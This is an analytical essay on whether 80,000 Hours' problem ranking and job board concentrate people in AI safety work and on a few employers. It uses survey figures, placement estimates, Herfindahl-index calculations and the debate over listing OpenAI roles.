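| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, someone who has asked ten people would learn far more from one outsider than from ninety more people in the same circle.

Nobody has measured how correlated the errors are among the people who inform 80,000 Hours' ranking, but there are reasons to expect the correlation to be high. Most of them share the organisation's worldview, and much of the research comes from Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. If these people all overestimate how soon AI will transform the world, or how much anyone can do about it, surveying more of them won't reveal the mistake.

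Because of the same overlap, evidence that seems to confirm the ranking may not be independent of it. Coefficient Giving pays for many of the jobs and fellowships on the top-ranked problem, so if it overrates that problem, the research, the ranking and the number of openings could all reflect the same mistake. Ruth may see plenty of openings and conclude that employers agree with the ranking. A chatbot might not give her an independent second opinion either, because its answer could be a summary of 80,000 Hours' website.

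*Combining Overlapping Information* examines how to combine the opinions of experts who share information. The basic precaution is to count shared evidence only once. If two advisers have each read six reports, and five of these are the same, Ruth has the benefit of seven reports, not twelve. She can find out about the overlap by asking each adviser how they reached their view as well as what it is. The staff who compile the ranking could take a precaution like the Sanhedrin's by asking advisers for their own rankings before reminding them of the current one.

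### The shift towards AGI in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, said the staff mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI, which requires a system to do as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

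Staff at 80,000 Hours gave three main reasons. They thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They thought there was limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. And they thought the organization was well placed to help more people act during that time. They also said they had too few staff to cover AI safety well while writing about other subjects.

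AI risk had topped the ranking since 2016, so the announcement mostly affected what the staff would research and promote. They expected about 80% of podcast episodes to be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. They would stop writing new articles on problems unrelated to AI, though the old ones would stay online. They would also accept fewer people for advising whose main interest wasn't AI. They would still list roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change on the job board, but would choose them more automatically and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which assesses charities.

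Many readers objected in the discussion of *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). A commenter named Rockwell argued that smaller projects could not soon replace a broad advice service that had spent thirteen years improving and earning trust, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, expected the group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Romain Barbe had discovered effective altruism through the site and was quite sure he would have skipped one about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI. His case suggests that, even for work on AI, a broad site can bring in people whom a narrower one would miss.

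Some of the critics worked on AI themselves and worried about what would happen if one influential organisation was wrong. Zach Groff agreed that AI was probably the most pressing problem but thought this too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to it entirely. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, was concerned that a few staff had made a decision that could change the character of a whole community, most of which probably did not share their view of AGI.

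The staff accepted much of this. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined, called the change "definitely a hit" to the number of newcomers but thought it was worth it. Cody Fenwick said they had considered a separate website, but the existing one would still have failed to convey how urgent they thought the problem was. He also pointed out that the career guide would still help readers think through different problems for themselves. Bowerman said every option involved a bet. Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours had introduced to AI safety as a student, thought that an adviser with strong views about where its advice should lead ought to say so. That is a good reply to the complaint that students would feel misled, but the stated view can still be wrong, and readers who trust it will then make the same mistake.

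Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at impressive but clearly not transformative abilities. Arden Koehler replied that its reputation might suffer, but that slow progress would probably be better for the world and she would still be glad to have given her uncertain view. Another commenter, Siebe Rozendal, asked why people never counted the credit the organisation would get if it turned out to be right.

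AI has advanced quickly since the announcement. Models have become much better at long tasks, which David Mathers had cited as a weakness in the same discussion when he questioned one of the forecasts behind the decision. The worries about credibility and about newcomers finding AI risk too abstract are therefore much weaker than they were in March 2025.

The date of AGI's arrival is less certain. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* described "AGI by 2030" as plausible. It now refers to the next decade, and a note explains that staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. A few years could matter a great deal to someone who gave up a doctorate because there seemed to be too little time. If the earlier date was too soon, many readers will have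 made that same choice.

Fast AI progress doesn't restore a broad entry point or show that the recommended work will succeed. Geoffrey Miller thought there was no credible way to make the transition to AGI go well, and that 80,000 Hours should therefore call for a halt to development. Koehler replied that the new strategy included research into a pause, but that she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and more pessimistic about persuading the world to stop. If Miller is right, most entrants are pursuing the wrong plan, and they have less time to discover this when progress is faster.

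A commenter called untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to the broader approach if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The staff had promised in the announcement to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, but warned that they would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. The current version of the page repeats the promise but lists no signs. The commitment untanglerfish wanted would probably have made no difference so far, because AI has progressed so quickly. It also would not have covered other ways the strategy could fail, such as far more people wanting to work on AI safety than the field could employ, though the staff could still publish a threshold for that.

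### Probably Good and other advisers

Readers who doubt 80,000 Hours can get career advice elsewhere. Conor Barnes, who works on its job board, described a rough division of labour in which 80,000 Hours concentrates on existential risk, Probably Good on global health and Animal Advocacy Careers on animal welfare. Probably Good also tries to give more weight to uncertainty about facts and values, and emphasises helping readers make their own decisions over giving them final answers.

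This makes Probably Good a useful second opinion for someone choosing between global health and AI. It is less useful to someone who has chosen AI and wants to know whether loss of control should rank above power concentration. Probably Good tends to refer people who already share 80,000 Hours' priorities back to 80,000 Hours, which it regards as the specialist in those areas. The referral is reasonable, but it gives the reader the same ranking again.

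Other groups also direct people to 80,000 Hours or use its material. High Impact Engineers' *Career* recommends both organisations to engineers. A student organiser who replied to Birnbaum said his group held mandatory one-on-one career conversations using a worksheet "shamelessly poached" from 80,000 Hours, and took most of its career readings from the organisation's guide. A worksheet or general guide can help people think without telling them which problem to choose, but the group is not a fully separate source of advice. In an older post, 80,000 Hours reported survey results showing that it had become the biggest route into effective altruism, and acknowledged that it wasn't the ideal introduction for everyone. Many people who now advise others therefore probably started with its material.

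More independent advisers could appear. A commenter named Jason argued that career advice is not a natural monopoly because nothing stops others from offering it, though he would have liked more warning of the change. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted broad career resources to exist but said the centre wasn't the right place for them at the time. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of this work. To provide a real check on the ranking, a new adviser would have to do its own research on AI, which is expensive.

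Inviting critics is easier. A commenter called JWS suggested that the podcast interview more people with well-reasoned doubts about the staff's view of AGI, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. JWS argued that this would test the staff's position and might persuade listeners who distrust the AI safety community. By the formula above, one well-informed outside critic could be worth more than several further guests who agree with each other.

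### The case for a shared view

Comparing world problems takes months of specialised work, and most readers lack the time and contacts to do it. If ten small organisations each tried, they would repeat much of each other's reading and might all do it badly. Even 80,000 Hours, the largest of these advisers, once had a research team of only two.

Relying on one adviser can also be the cautious choice. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) considers a person who knows how accurate each source is but not how the sources' errors are related. If there are only two possible states of the world and two actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to use one source and ignore the rest. For more complicated decisions, it can be better to combine several sources, up to a limit that depends on the decision. The first result supports a reader who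 follows only the best adviser, but its guarantee applies to one person's decision and doesn't extend to a field in which everyone picks the same adviser.

Independent judgement also does little to cancel out readers' errors, because their career choices are not averaged the way estimates can be. Someone who chooses badly spends years on the wrong problem, even if someone else makes the opposite mistake. Spreading people across problems does provide some insurance, though, because each additional person working on the same problem adds less.

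Suppose 100 people already work on each of two problems, and only one of the problems will turn out to matter. The good done is 100 times the natural logarithm of the number of people working on the one that matters. An adviser has an 80% chance of picking the right problem, and 500 readers are about to choose between the two.

| What the readers do | Gain if the adviser is right | Gain if the adviser is wrong | Average gain |
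|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the adviser | 179 | 0 | 143 |
| 460 follow, 40 choose the other problem | 172 | 34 | 145 |
| Each judges alone, and 55% choose correctly | 132 | 132 | 132 |

Following the adviser does better on average than judging alone, unless about 64% or more of readers would choose correctly on their own. That threshold is lower than the adviser's 80%, but people new to a field may still not reach it. Readers judging alone would not be fully independent either, since many have read the same news and know the same people.

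The best result comes when 8% of people work on the alternative and the rest follow the adviser. This gives up about 4% of the gain if the adviser is right, but avoids a total loss if the adviser is wrong. 80,000 Hours' own suggested portfolio is more cautious, with 15% of people working on neglected problems that might later rank first.

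## How many people does career advice move?

Advice can cause herding only if enough people act on it, and there is a good case that few do. AI is constantly in the news, so people can hear that it might be dangerous without visiting a careers website. AI companies pay well, and most engineers have heard of them. Funders decide how many fellowships and research posts exist, and employers decide who gets them. A commenter discussing *The case for AI safety capacity building work* on the forum LessWrong expected much more money for AI safety very soon, from Anthropic donors, and a "broader societal wakeup about risks from AI". The commenter meant this as an argument for training more people, but it also suggests that many of those people would enter the field anyway.

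The field's limited capacity to take on new people strengthens the case. Conor Barnes of the 80,000 Hours job board points out that organisations working on neglected issues don't necessarily have "the management capacity to absorb more people". If they don't, advice might change which newcomers they hire without changing the size of the field.

80,000 Hours is also less well known than its critics sometimes assume. It cites surveys suggesting that more than 95% of college graduates have never heard of it. Even among people involved in effective altruism, about 45% of those who described in the 2024 EA Survey how they first heard of the movement had heard of it without any outreach from the movement, for example through a friend or a newspaper article.

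All this is more convincing about how many people enter AI safety than about where they work. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, a popular list can determine which employers get hundreds of applications and which get five. In a field this small, even a little-known adviser could have a large effect.

### The audience

The figures on reach are the easiest to collect and the furthest from an actual career change. These are from the review of 2023 to mid-2025 by 80,000 Hours:

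| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Jobs listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on job listings | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

Visits overcount readers, since keen readers come back many times, and a click shows only that someone looked at a vacancy. An application for advising is a better sign of influence, because it takes some effort and the applicant is presumably thinking about a change. In 2024 there was one application for every 700 visits. Applications grew more than tenfold in four years, but calls grew more slowly, and by 2024 the advisers held about one call for every seven applications. Most applicants therefore had to rely on the published advice, which is the same for everyone.

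80,000 Hours bought some of this traffic, spending $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The campaigns mostly met their targets, but an internal analysis in 2025 found that they were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the staff wanted. 80,000 Hours then cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. Visits fell by about half, to about 3.5 million a year by May 2026, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to the cut. The visitors it lost were probably the least likely to change careers, so its influence probably fell by less than its traffic.

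The videos reach far more people. According to 80,000 Hours, by May 2026 the first AI in Context film had more than 10 million views, and a later one, about an incident with the chatbot Grok, had more than 3 million. If one view in 100,000 of the first film led someone into AI safety, that would be 100 people, which is a lot for this field. A rate that low would be almost impossible to detect by studying viewers, so detecting it would require asking people who enter the field what led them there.

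It is too early to judge the new book's effect on careers. The latest update listed in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covers the second half of 2025, before the new edition came out. About 60,000 people read the 2017 edition, and Penguin hopes the new one will reach about 200,000 within two years. 80,000 Hours' *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* includes several stories of people who changed careers after using the older material. One of them, Jared Wilhelm, decided to leave the US government after more than two decades and heard about 80,000 Hours from a fighter pilot at the Pentagon. He read the career reviews and an earlier edition of the book, spoke to the advisers and moved into AI governance.

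### What people report as an influence

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than chose any other factor. On a separate question, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal contacts.

Neither figure measures the share of people whom 80,000 Hours moved into AI safety. The first is about joining a movement, and many of its members work on something else or only donate. Respondents could tick as many factors from a list as they liked, and they ticked nearly four on average. The second question covered only the previous twelve months, and the 34% combines the website, podcast, job board and advising. Someone who had worked in AI safety for years could tick the podcast because an episode helped them with their current job.

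Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 1,850 people answered the survey's questions on priorities. Of all the survey's respondents, 18.5% had found it through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the 59% to 53%, so recruitment explains only a small part of the result.

A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving addresses the question more directly. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, reports that the foundation asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, and they included staff at AI companies and AI safety organisations. Respondents listed their top four influences without being shown any options, so they could give answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The most common influences were university groups, listed by 25%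 of respondents, and 80,000 Hours, listed by 20%, or 66 people. Three in five respondents named at least one programme that Asya's team was funding.

Twenty per cent is a better guide than 59%, because people had to think of 80,000 Hours unprompted and could give only four answers. But it doesn't mean that a fifth of them would be doing something else without 80,000 Hours. Asya adds summaries of eight careers, and only one, Catherine's, starts with 80,000 Hours. She found the site before university while searching the internet for career advice. She then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, where friends argued with her about AI safety, and went on to fellowships at ERA and GovAI. Without the website, she might still have met the same friends at Oxford, or she might never have gone to the group.

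### Known placements

The staff at 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the job board and taken it up in 2024, about one for every 6,800 clicks. They expect their tracking to miss many cases, because reports arrive late and many people never report back. They think the true number could be up to three times as high, which would be 426 for 2024.

Not all of these people entered AI safety, because the board also lists roles in areas such as global health and animal welfare. The total also includes volunteer projects and grants, so some of the people did not get a job. Others must have already worked in the field and changed employers.

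In a more recent survey of employers, 80,000 Hours contacted 91 organisations and learned of about 181 further placements, though some may date from earlier years. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates. That is a large share for a single website, and it is the best evidence here that the board affects hiring. The 21% figure probably overstates the average, since employers that get little from the board have less reason to answer a survey about it. The employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024.

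Headhunting moves fewer people. From 2023 to mid-2025 the staff ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. The service has since grown, and De Santis reported in August 2026 that it had helped to place more than 40 people since the start of 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the last quarter. Because the staff test whether a search made a difference, the headhunting figures are firmer than those for the job board, but the test covers only the employer's side. A placement can pass even if the candidate came from another AI safety organisation, in which case the field has gained no one.

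### The size of the field

Whether 142 placements is a lot depends on how many people enter AI safety each year, and nobody counts them. People disagree even about how many already work in the field, mostly because they define it differently.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, its narrowest category, and that fewer than 10,000 work on AI risks overall, its widest. An independent organisation-by-organisation count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time posts, 620 in technical work and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy.

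The independent count also shows how rough such figures are. It lists ten staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, although a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice. The count also omits most academics who work on safety at ordinary computer science departments, and many Chinese groups.

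The field's growth rate is uncertain for the same reasons. A curve fitted to the number of technical posts since 2010 rises by 21% a year. A similar count in 2022 found 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, and an increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search for governance organisations, so 25% is a reasonable working figure.

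### The share of a year's entrants

If the field grew by 25% in 2024 and also replaced 10% of its staff, new entrants would have equalled 35% of the people there at the start of the year. Based on the independent count, a narrowly defined field had about 750 people at that point, so it would have had about 260 entrants. A broadly defined field of 5,000 would have had 1,750.

If every placement had brought a new person into the field, the 142 known placements would make up 8% of entrants to the broad field, and the possible 426 would make up 164% of entrants to the narrow one. The second figure is impossible, so many of the placements must not have brought in anyone new. The table is based on guesses that half of the placements were paid posts in AI safety and that half of the people in those posts were new to the field.

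| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field at the start of 2024 | 5,000 | 750 |
| Entrants during the year | 1,750 | 260 |
| Placements through the job board | 142 | 426 |
| Placements of entrants to AI safety | 36 | 107 |
| Share of all entrants | 2% | 41% |

The high case is hard to believe because it combines the largest possible number of placements with the smallest field, even though the board lists jobs at many employers that the narrow count excludes. The low case errs in the other direction because it assumes that the staff have heard about every placement. Assuming a field of 2,000 and twice the known placements, the share is about 10%, or 71 people out of 700.

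Someone who found a job on the board might have found it anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* applies the counterfactual test to both the person and the employer. If half of the 71 would have entered the field anyway, and employers could have replaced three-quarters of the rest with equally good candidates, that leaves nine people. On those assumptions, the view that advice has little effect is nearly right about the size of the field.

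It may still be wrong about herding. The other 62 people did not add to the field, but some of them may have joined a different employer or started on a different problem than they otherwise would have. None of the published figures measures this. They also miss people like Catherine, who read the website early on and found a job through someone else, so the influence of the advice as a whole could be larger than the job board's share.

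### Who answers, and who gets the credit

People an organisation has helped are easier for it to find and more willing to answer its surveys. For an earlier survey of its users, 80,000 Hours drew partly on lists of people whose career changes it had already rated, and team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. Others saw a banner on the website. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but the percentages describe people who liked the service enough to reply. Coefficient Giving's survey has a milder version of this problem. The foundation chose respondents whose work it thought valuable, and it funds several of the programmes they named.

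Self-reports also depend on memory and on what makes a good story. People tend to remember the article that changed their mind better than the six months of news that prepared them for it, so they may give the article too much credit. Self-reports can also understate a ranking's influence. A student who got the idea from a friend will name the friend, even if the friend got it from the problem ranking, and someone who asked a chatbot may never learn which website the answer came from.

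Several programmes can also count the same person. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes being a freelance web designer, already uneasy about AI's effect on web design, who was gripped by an AI in Context film that YouTube recommended. Marais then took an introductory course on effective altruism, had career calls with Probably Good and AI Safety Quest, volunteered for two AI safety organisations, attended a conference in London and took a short BlueDot course. At least four organisations could fairly report that they had helped, and if each counted one career change, their reports would add up to four people instead of one. Marais still had no paid work in the field by June 2026 and so would not have appeared in a count of placements.

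### A study of borderline applicants

80,000 Hours could measure the effect of its calls by comparing applicants who only just get one with those who just miss out. Suppose the staff score every application out of 100 and accept those with 70 or more. Applicants who score 71 will on average be very similar to those who score 69, apart from the call. If 15% of the people just above the bar work in AI safety two years later and 10% of those just below it do, the calls moved about five people in every hundred. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Pistolesi's *Advising students on their field of study* used it in France, where universities sent applicants reviews of their chances of graduating, based on their school grades. It compared students who had similar grades but different reviews.

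Drawing lots would be more reliable. The advisers could accept the clearly strong applicants, turn down the clearly weak ones and choose at random among those in between, where their judgement is least certain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, they would need about 680 people in each group. With more than 9,000 applications a year, that is feasible over two years, though about half of a year's calls would have to go to people chosen by lottery.

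There is reason to expect a smaller effect, which would be much harder to detect. Gurantz (2020) studied American school-leavers with high marks and low or middle incomes, some of whom were randomly chosen to be offered free advice by phone, text and video. The offer raised the share who went to a college with a high graduation rate by 2.7 percentage points. Detecting a rise of that size from 10% would take more than 2,100 people in each group.

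Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two randomised trials of this kind of career advice. One tested hour-long calls modelled on those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested a nine-week online course. 68 of the 134 applicants for a call and 161 of the 321 applicants for the course were randomly invited to take part. After six months, the invited groups had made somewhat more promising changes to their careers and plans. But more people in the control groups had stopped answering, so the groups were no longer comparable. When the think tank Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, none of the differences was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants on LinkedIn. A study of AI safety advising should do this for all participants from the start, because it works whether or not they reply.

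The advisers may already have usable data. In 2025 they became more selective about whom they offered calls, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth. The staff could compare what happened to people who were turned down but would have got a call a year earlier with what happened to similar people who did get one that year. They would need to allow for how much the job market changed in between.

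A study of calls would show little about the rankings' influence, because most applicants have read them before they apply. 80,000 Hours could test that influence through its newsletter, which had more than 560,000 subscribers at the end of 2024. It could send a random half of them an issue that opens with engineered pandemics, and the other half one that opens with loss of control. The staff could then see whether the two groups look at different jobs, and later whether they take them.

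Employers would have to help trace the people they did not hire. For instance, the nonprofit that hired Ruth will know who its second choice was and could ask that person what they did next.

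## Do job boards concentrate applicants on a few employers?

A job board could affect where people work even if it brought nobody new into the field. Whether it sends applicants to the same few employers depends on which jobs its staff choose to list, how readers use the list, and how many people each employer decides to hire.

### How the 80,000 Hours board works

80,000 Hours gives most listings a quick check, which it uses only when its staff already know the employer and the type of role. When they don't know an employer, they look at the role for longer and sometimes consult an outside expert. A tenth role at Anthropic therefore takes less work to add than a first role at an organisation they don't know. However, 80,000 Hours warns that it may miss good jobs at very large employers, which advertise more jobs than its staff can review.

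Each listing on the 80,000 Hours job board has tags for the problem, the required skills and experience, the location and the type of role. The board had 909 roles at the end of August 2026, so most readers probably filter by these tags. When the newest roles are shown first, the staff's ratings affect only the order within each day. A separate view shows 54 organisations and collections of roles, which is the closest the board comes to a list of recommended employers.

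After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI in 2025, Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, began giving more prominence to jobs that might help make AGI go well. According to 80,000 Hours, he added tags for highlighted roles and tested sorting by relevance as well as date. The board's organisations view used to show leading employers across many problems, but now concentrates on those with promising AI jobs, plus some in biosecurity. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, the staff accepted that they might miss less established employers.

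The team tried other ranking algorithms at the end of 2025 and found that the existing one performed best. 80,000 Hours reported that it also launched a test version of a portal that gives each user personalized job recommendations. If these recommendations vary with people's skills, they could spread applicants across employers more than a single ranking for everyone does.

A second change followed in July 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes announced that the board would no longer carry mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Junior roles would stay, mainly because people could learn skills in them that might later be useful in AI work. Barnes didn't expect to lose many readers. Since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 8% only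 or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two.

In 2024, by contrast, roles in AI safety and policy received about 240,000 clicks, a quarter of the total, according to 80,000 Hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts clicks and the other people, and the later category includes related work such as biosecurity. Still, the difference is so large that the 2025 change probably altered either what readers look at or who uses the board.

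### Other boards

The job lists overlap, so someone who doubts one and consults another will see many of the same roles. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026) says the board includes most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of those that Probably Good highlights. AI Safety Fundamentals, which offers courses, no longer runs its own job board. Its page *Working on AI Safety* recommends the 80,000 Hours board instead, because that board covers a wider range of jobs.

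A newer board, AI Safety Careers, gathers vacancies from public sources and from employers' careers pages and hiring systems. Employers can also submit jobs, which is free while the site is in its test phase. 80,000 Hours takes suggestions too, so jobs reach the two boards in similar ways, but different people decide what to include.

*Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs* asks how a new job board should treat borderline roles such as model security, data platforms, compliance, and trust and safety. A large AI company may have dozens of these jobs, while a research nonprofit may have none. A board that accepts more of them will therefore draw a larger share of its listings from a few companies.

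### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first employer's share of the total, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all n employers. H is 1 if one employer has everything and 1/n if n employers have equal shares, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same concentration.

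The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* offers a small set of real figures. It takes vacancies directly from employers' own hiring systems, to avoid the bias that comes from someone choosing them by hand. Its *Coverage roster* gives 69 openings at eight employers:

| Employer | Openings | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 24 | 34.8% | 0.121 |
| Center for AI Safety | 15 | 21.7% | 0.047 |
| Apollo Research | 12 | 17.4% | 0.030 |
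| UK AI Security Institute | 6 | 8.7% | 0.008 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 7.2% | 0.005 |
| METR | 3 | 4.3% | 0.002 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2 | 2.9% | 0.001 |
| Eleos AI | 2 | 2.9% | 0.001 |
| Total | 69 | 100% | 0.215 |

An index of 0.215 is what four to five employers of equal size would produce. With only eight employers, the index can't fall below 0.125, however evenly they hire. The roster leaves out openings at Redwood Research and GovAI, which someone has to enter by hand, and keeps Anthropic separate because most of its jobs aren't in safety. The table is therefore more useful as an example of the method than as a description of the field.

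*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The listings came from 540 organisations. Anthropic had 253 of them (6.9%) and the UK AI Security Institute had 215 (5.9%). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek together had 645 (17.7%). By comparison, 53 nongovernmental organisations had 440, about eight each.

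Zurek doesn't calculate an index, but these figures limit what it could be. H cannot exceed the largest share, so if Anthropic was the biggest employer, as seems likely, H was at most 0.069. If the other employers in each group had equal numbers of listings, H was about 0.012. These values are equivalent to between 14 and 85 equal-sized employers, so the listings as a whole were not very concentrated.

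For some applicants, the listings were concentrated among a few employers. The six AI companies had about 46% of the listings that called for information security skills and 33% of those for software engineering, but only 15% of those for research and 10% of those for policy. A policy specialist who uses the board therefore sees a much wider choice of employers than a software engineer does.

### Listings, applications and hires

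These figures count advertisements, which needn't match the number of applications or hires. Zurek points out that many employers fill posts without advertising them, that some advertise the same post more than once, and that one listing can cover several posts. In an invented example, four employers hire ten people each:

| Employer | Roles listed | Applications | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
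| A | 24 | 2,400 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 400 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

Employer A advertises its posts repeatedly, while the others fill some of theirs through people they know. Applications are even more concentrated on A than listings are, because readers recognise its name and the board highlights its roles. But each employer has the money and supervisors for ten new people, so they all hire the same number.

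The board can still do harm in this example. A receives 240 applications for every person it hires, while C and D receive ten. Many of A's applicants have wasted their time, and some of them would have been better than the people C and D hired. An index of hires wouldn't show this, because it doesn't measure how well recruits suit their jobs.

It is harder to tell how concentrated applications and hires are. In its reviews, 80,000 Hours reports total clicks on the board but doesn't break them down by employer. It does publish a breakdown by organisation of the placements it knows of from 2018 to 2024. People have found work through the board at employers including GovAI, Redwood Research, Constellation, METR and the leading AI companies. But a large employer will have many placements from any source, so to find out whether the board favoured it, someone would have to compare its share of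 the board's placements with its share of all hires in the field.

Employers don't seem to feel overwhelmed by the increase in weak applicants. When 80,000 Hours surveyed them in 2025, their median satisfaction with the job board was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024. That rating doesn't show whether smaller employers wanted more of the strong applicants.

### The dispute over AI companies

People have argued about the board mostly because it lists jobs at companies building the technology 80,000 Hours considers so dangerous. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an early 2024 post, objected that some of these jobs were not about safety at all and looked more like lobbying or engineering support. The same person had written to the staff nine months earlier to complain that applicants received no warning about how the companies had behaved.

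The staff replied that safety research inside AI companies was not harmful on balance, and that for some readers even a job outside safety could be the best next step. They removed one listing, for a prompt engineer and librarian. They also restored links to their article on the risks of working at an AI company, which had accidentally disappeared from the company descriptions.

In mid-2024, another user of the EA Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board altogether. They argued that the company had not given its safety team the computing power it had promised, and had used agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Safety researchers had also left, some saying they no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. The critic accepted that a few people might do useful work there, but only if they understood the company well and had a plan for dealing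 with it, which a public job board can't select for.

Barnes agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said that 80,000 Hours had already tightened its policy to list only security and direct safety work there. But Barnes didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and thought a job could be worth doing at an organisation whose mission the staff disagree with.

Several commenters doubted that readers would make this distinction, since the board described its jobs as "handpicked". One suggested splitting the board into two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to support and another for any job that might do good. The staff kept a single board, but that summer they replaced "recommend" with "post" in the description of OpenAI's jobs and added a note about the company's treatment of employees.

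By 2026, the warning was much stronger. 80,000 Hours now says on its OpenAI page that its staff "do not recommend almost any roles" at the company. The same page lists 30 OpenAI jobs in safety, policy and security, because the company may build AGI within a decade, which could make such work extremely important. The board had 16 OpenAI jobs in late June 2024, so listings have risen despite the stricter policy, perhaps because the company has grown.

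### Whether these jobs reduce risk

Security jobs are the easiest to justify. As Barnes pointed out, even someone who considers OpenAI reckless has good reason to want its models kept from thieves. In Zurek's data, 49% of the board's listings at AI companies called for security and 37% for research. But an equally skilled engineer with no interest in AI safety could protect the models just as well, so the case for sending readers to these jobs depends on a shortage of skilled applicants.

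In safety research, motives matter more. A researcher who worries about catastrophe may test for dangers that a colleague would ignore, and may object when managers want to release a model too soon. Defenders argue that the company will fill the post anyway, so it is better to have someone in it who cares. Critics answer that OpenAI has already employed many such people, who left because they could not change its course. They add that research on making models follow instructions helps the company sell its products, and that a safety team improves the company's reputation even if nobody listens to the team. In 2025, one critic argued that nobody had shown that superintelligent AI could be controlled. If so, safety work at these companies may only give people false confidence.

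Both sides of the argument are weaker if an equally able person would otherwise have filled the post. A reader who accepts it then adds little to the company's progress, and also little to safety unless concern about the risks changes how they do the work. The defence is therefore more convincing for people who can choose what to research or influence when a model is released than for those who carry out someone else's plans.

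The staff can hardly distinguish between these jobs by reading their advertisements. Barnes relied largely on how OpenAI described its teams, which the critics thought naive given the company's record. Barnes said what would count against listing a team's jobs, such as a year or so without relevant safety research, or a new statement of aims that gave safety less weight. These tests are useful, but a team could pass both and still have no influence on the company's decisions.

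One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board, asking who would do good work there and yet need a job board to tell them about it. Nearly everyone qualified for OpenAI's safety teams has heard of the company, so the listing would mostly affect undecided people, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. The same reasoning applies to any famous employer. The board adds most by listing obscure employers, because readers learn most from a listing when they didn't know the organisation existed.

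Removing OpenAI wouldn't necessarily spread applicants out, either, because many would probably turn to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which offer similar work. In the organisations view, 80,000 Hours has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, compared with 17 at the research nonprofit FAR AI and five at Redwood Research.

### Few employers or a selective board

80,000 Hours could reasonably reply that it didn't create this pattern. Few organisations work on AI safety and some are much bigger than the rest, so any accurate list of vacancies will repeat the same names. The companies' hiring also affects what the staff can list. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI than a year earlier and more at Google DeepMind.

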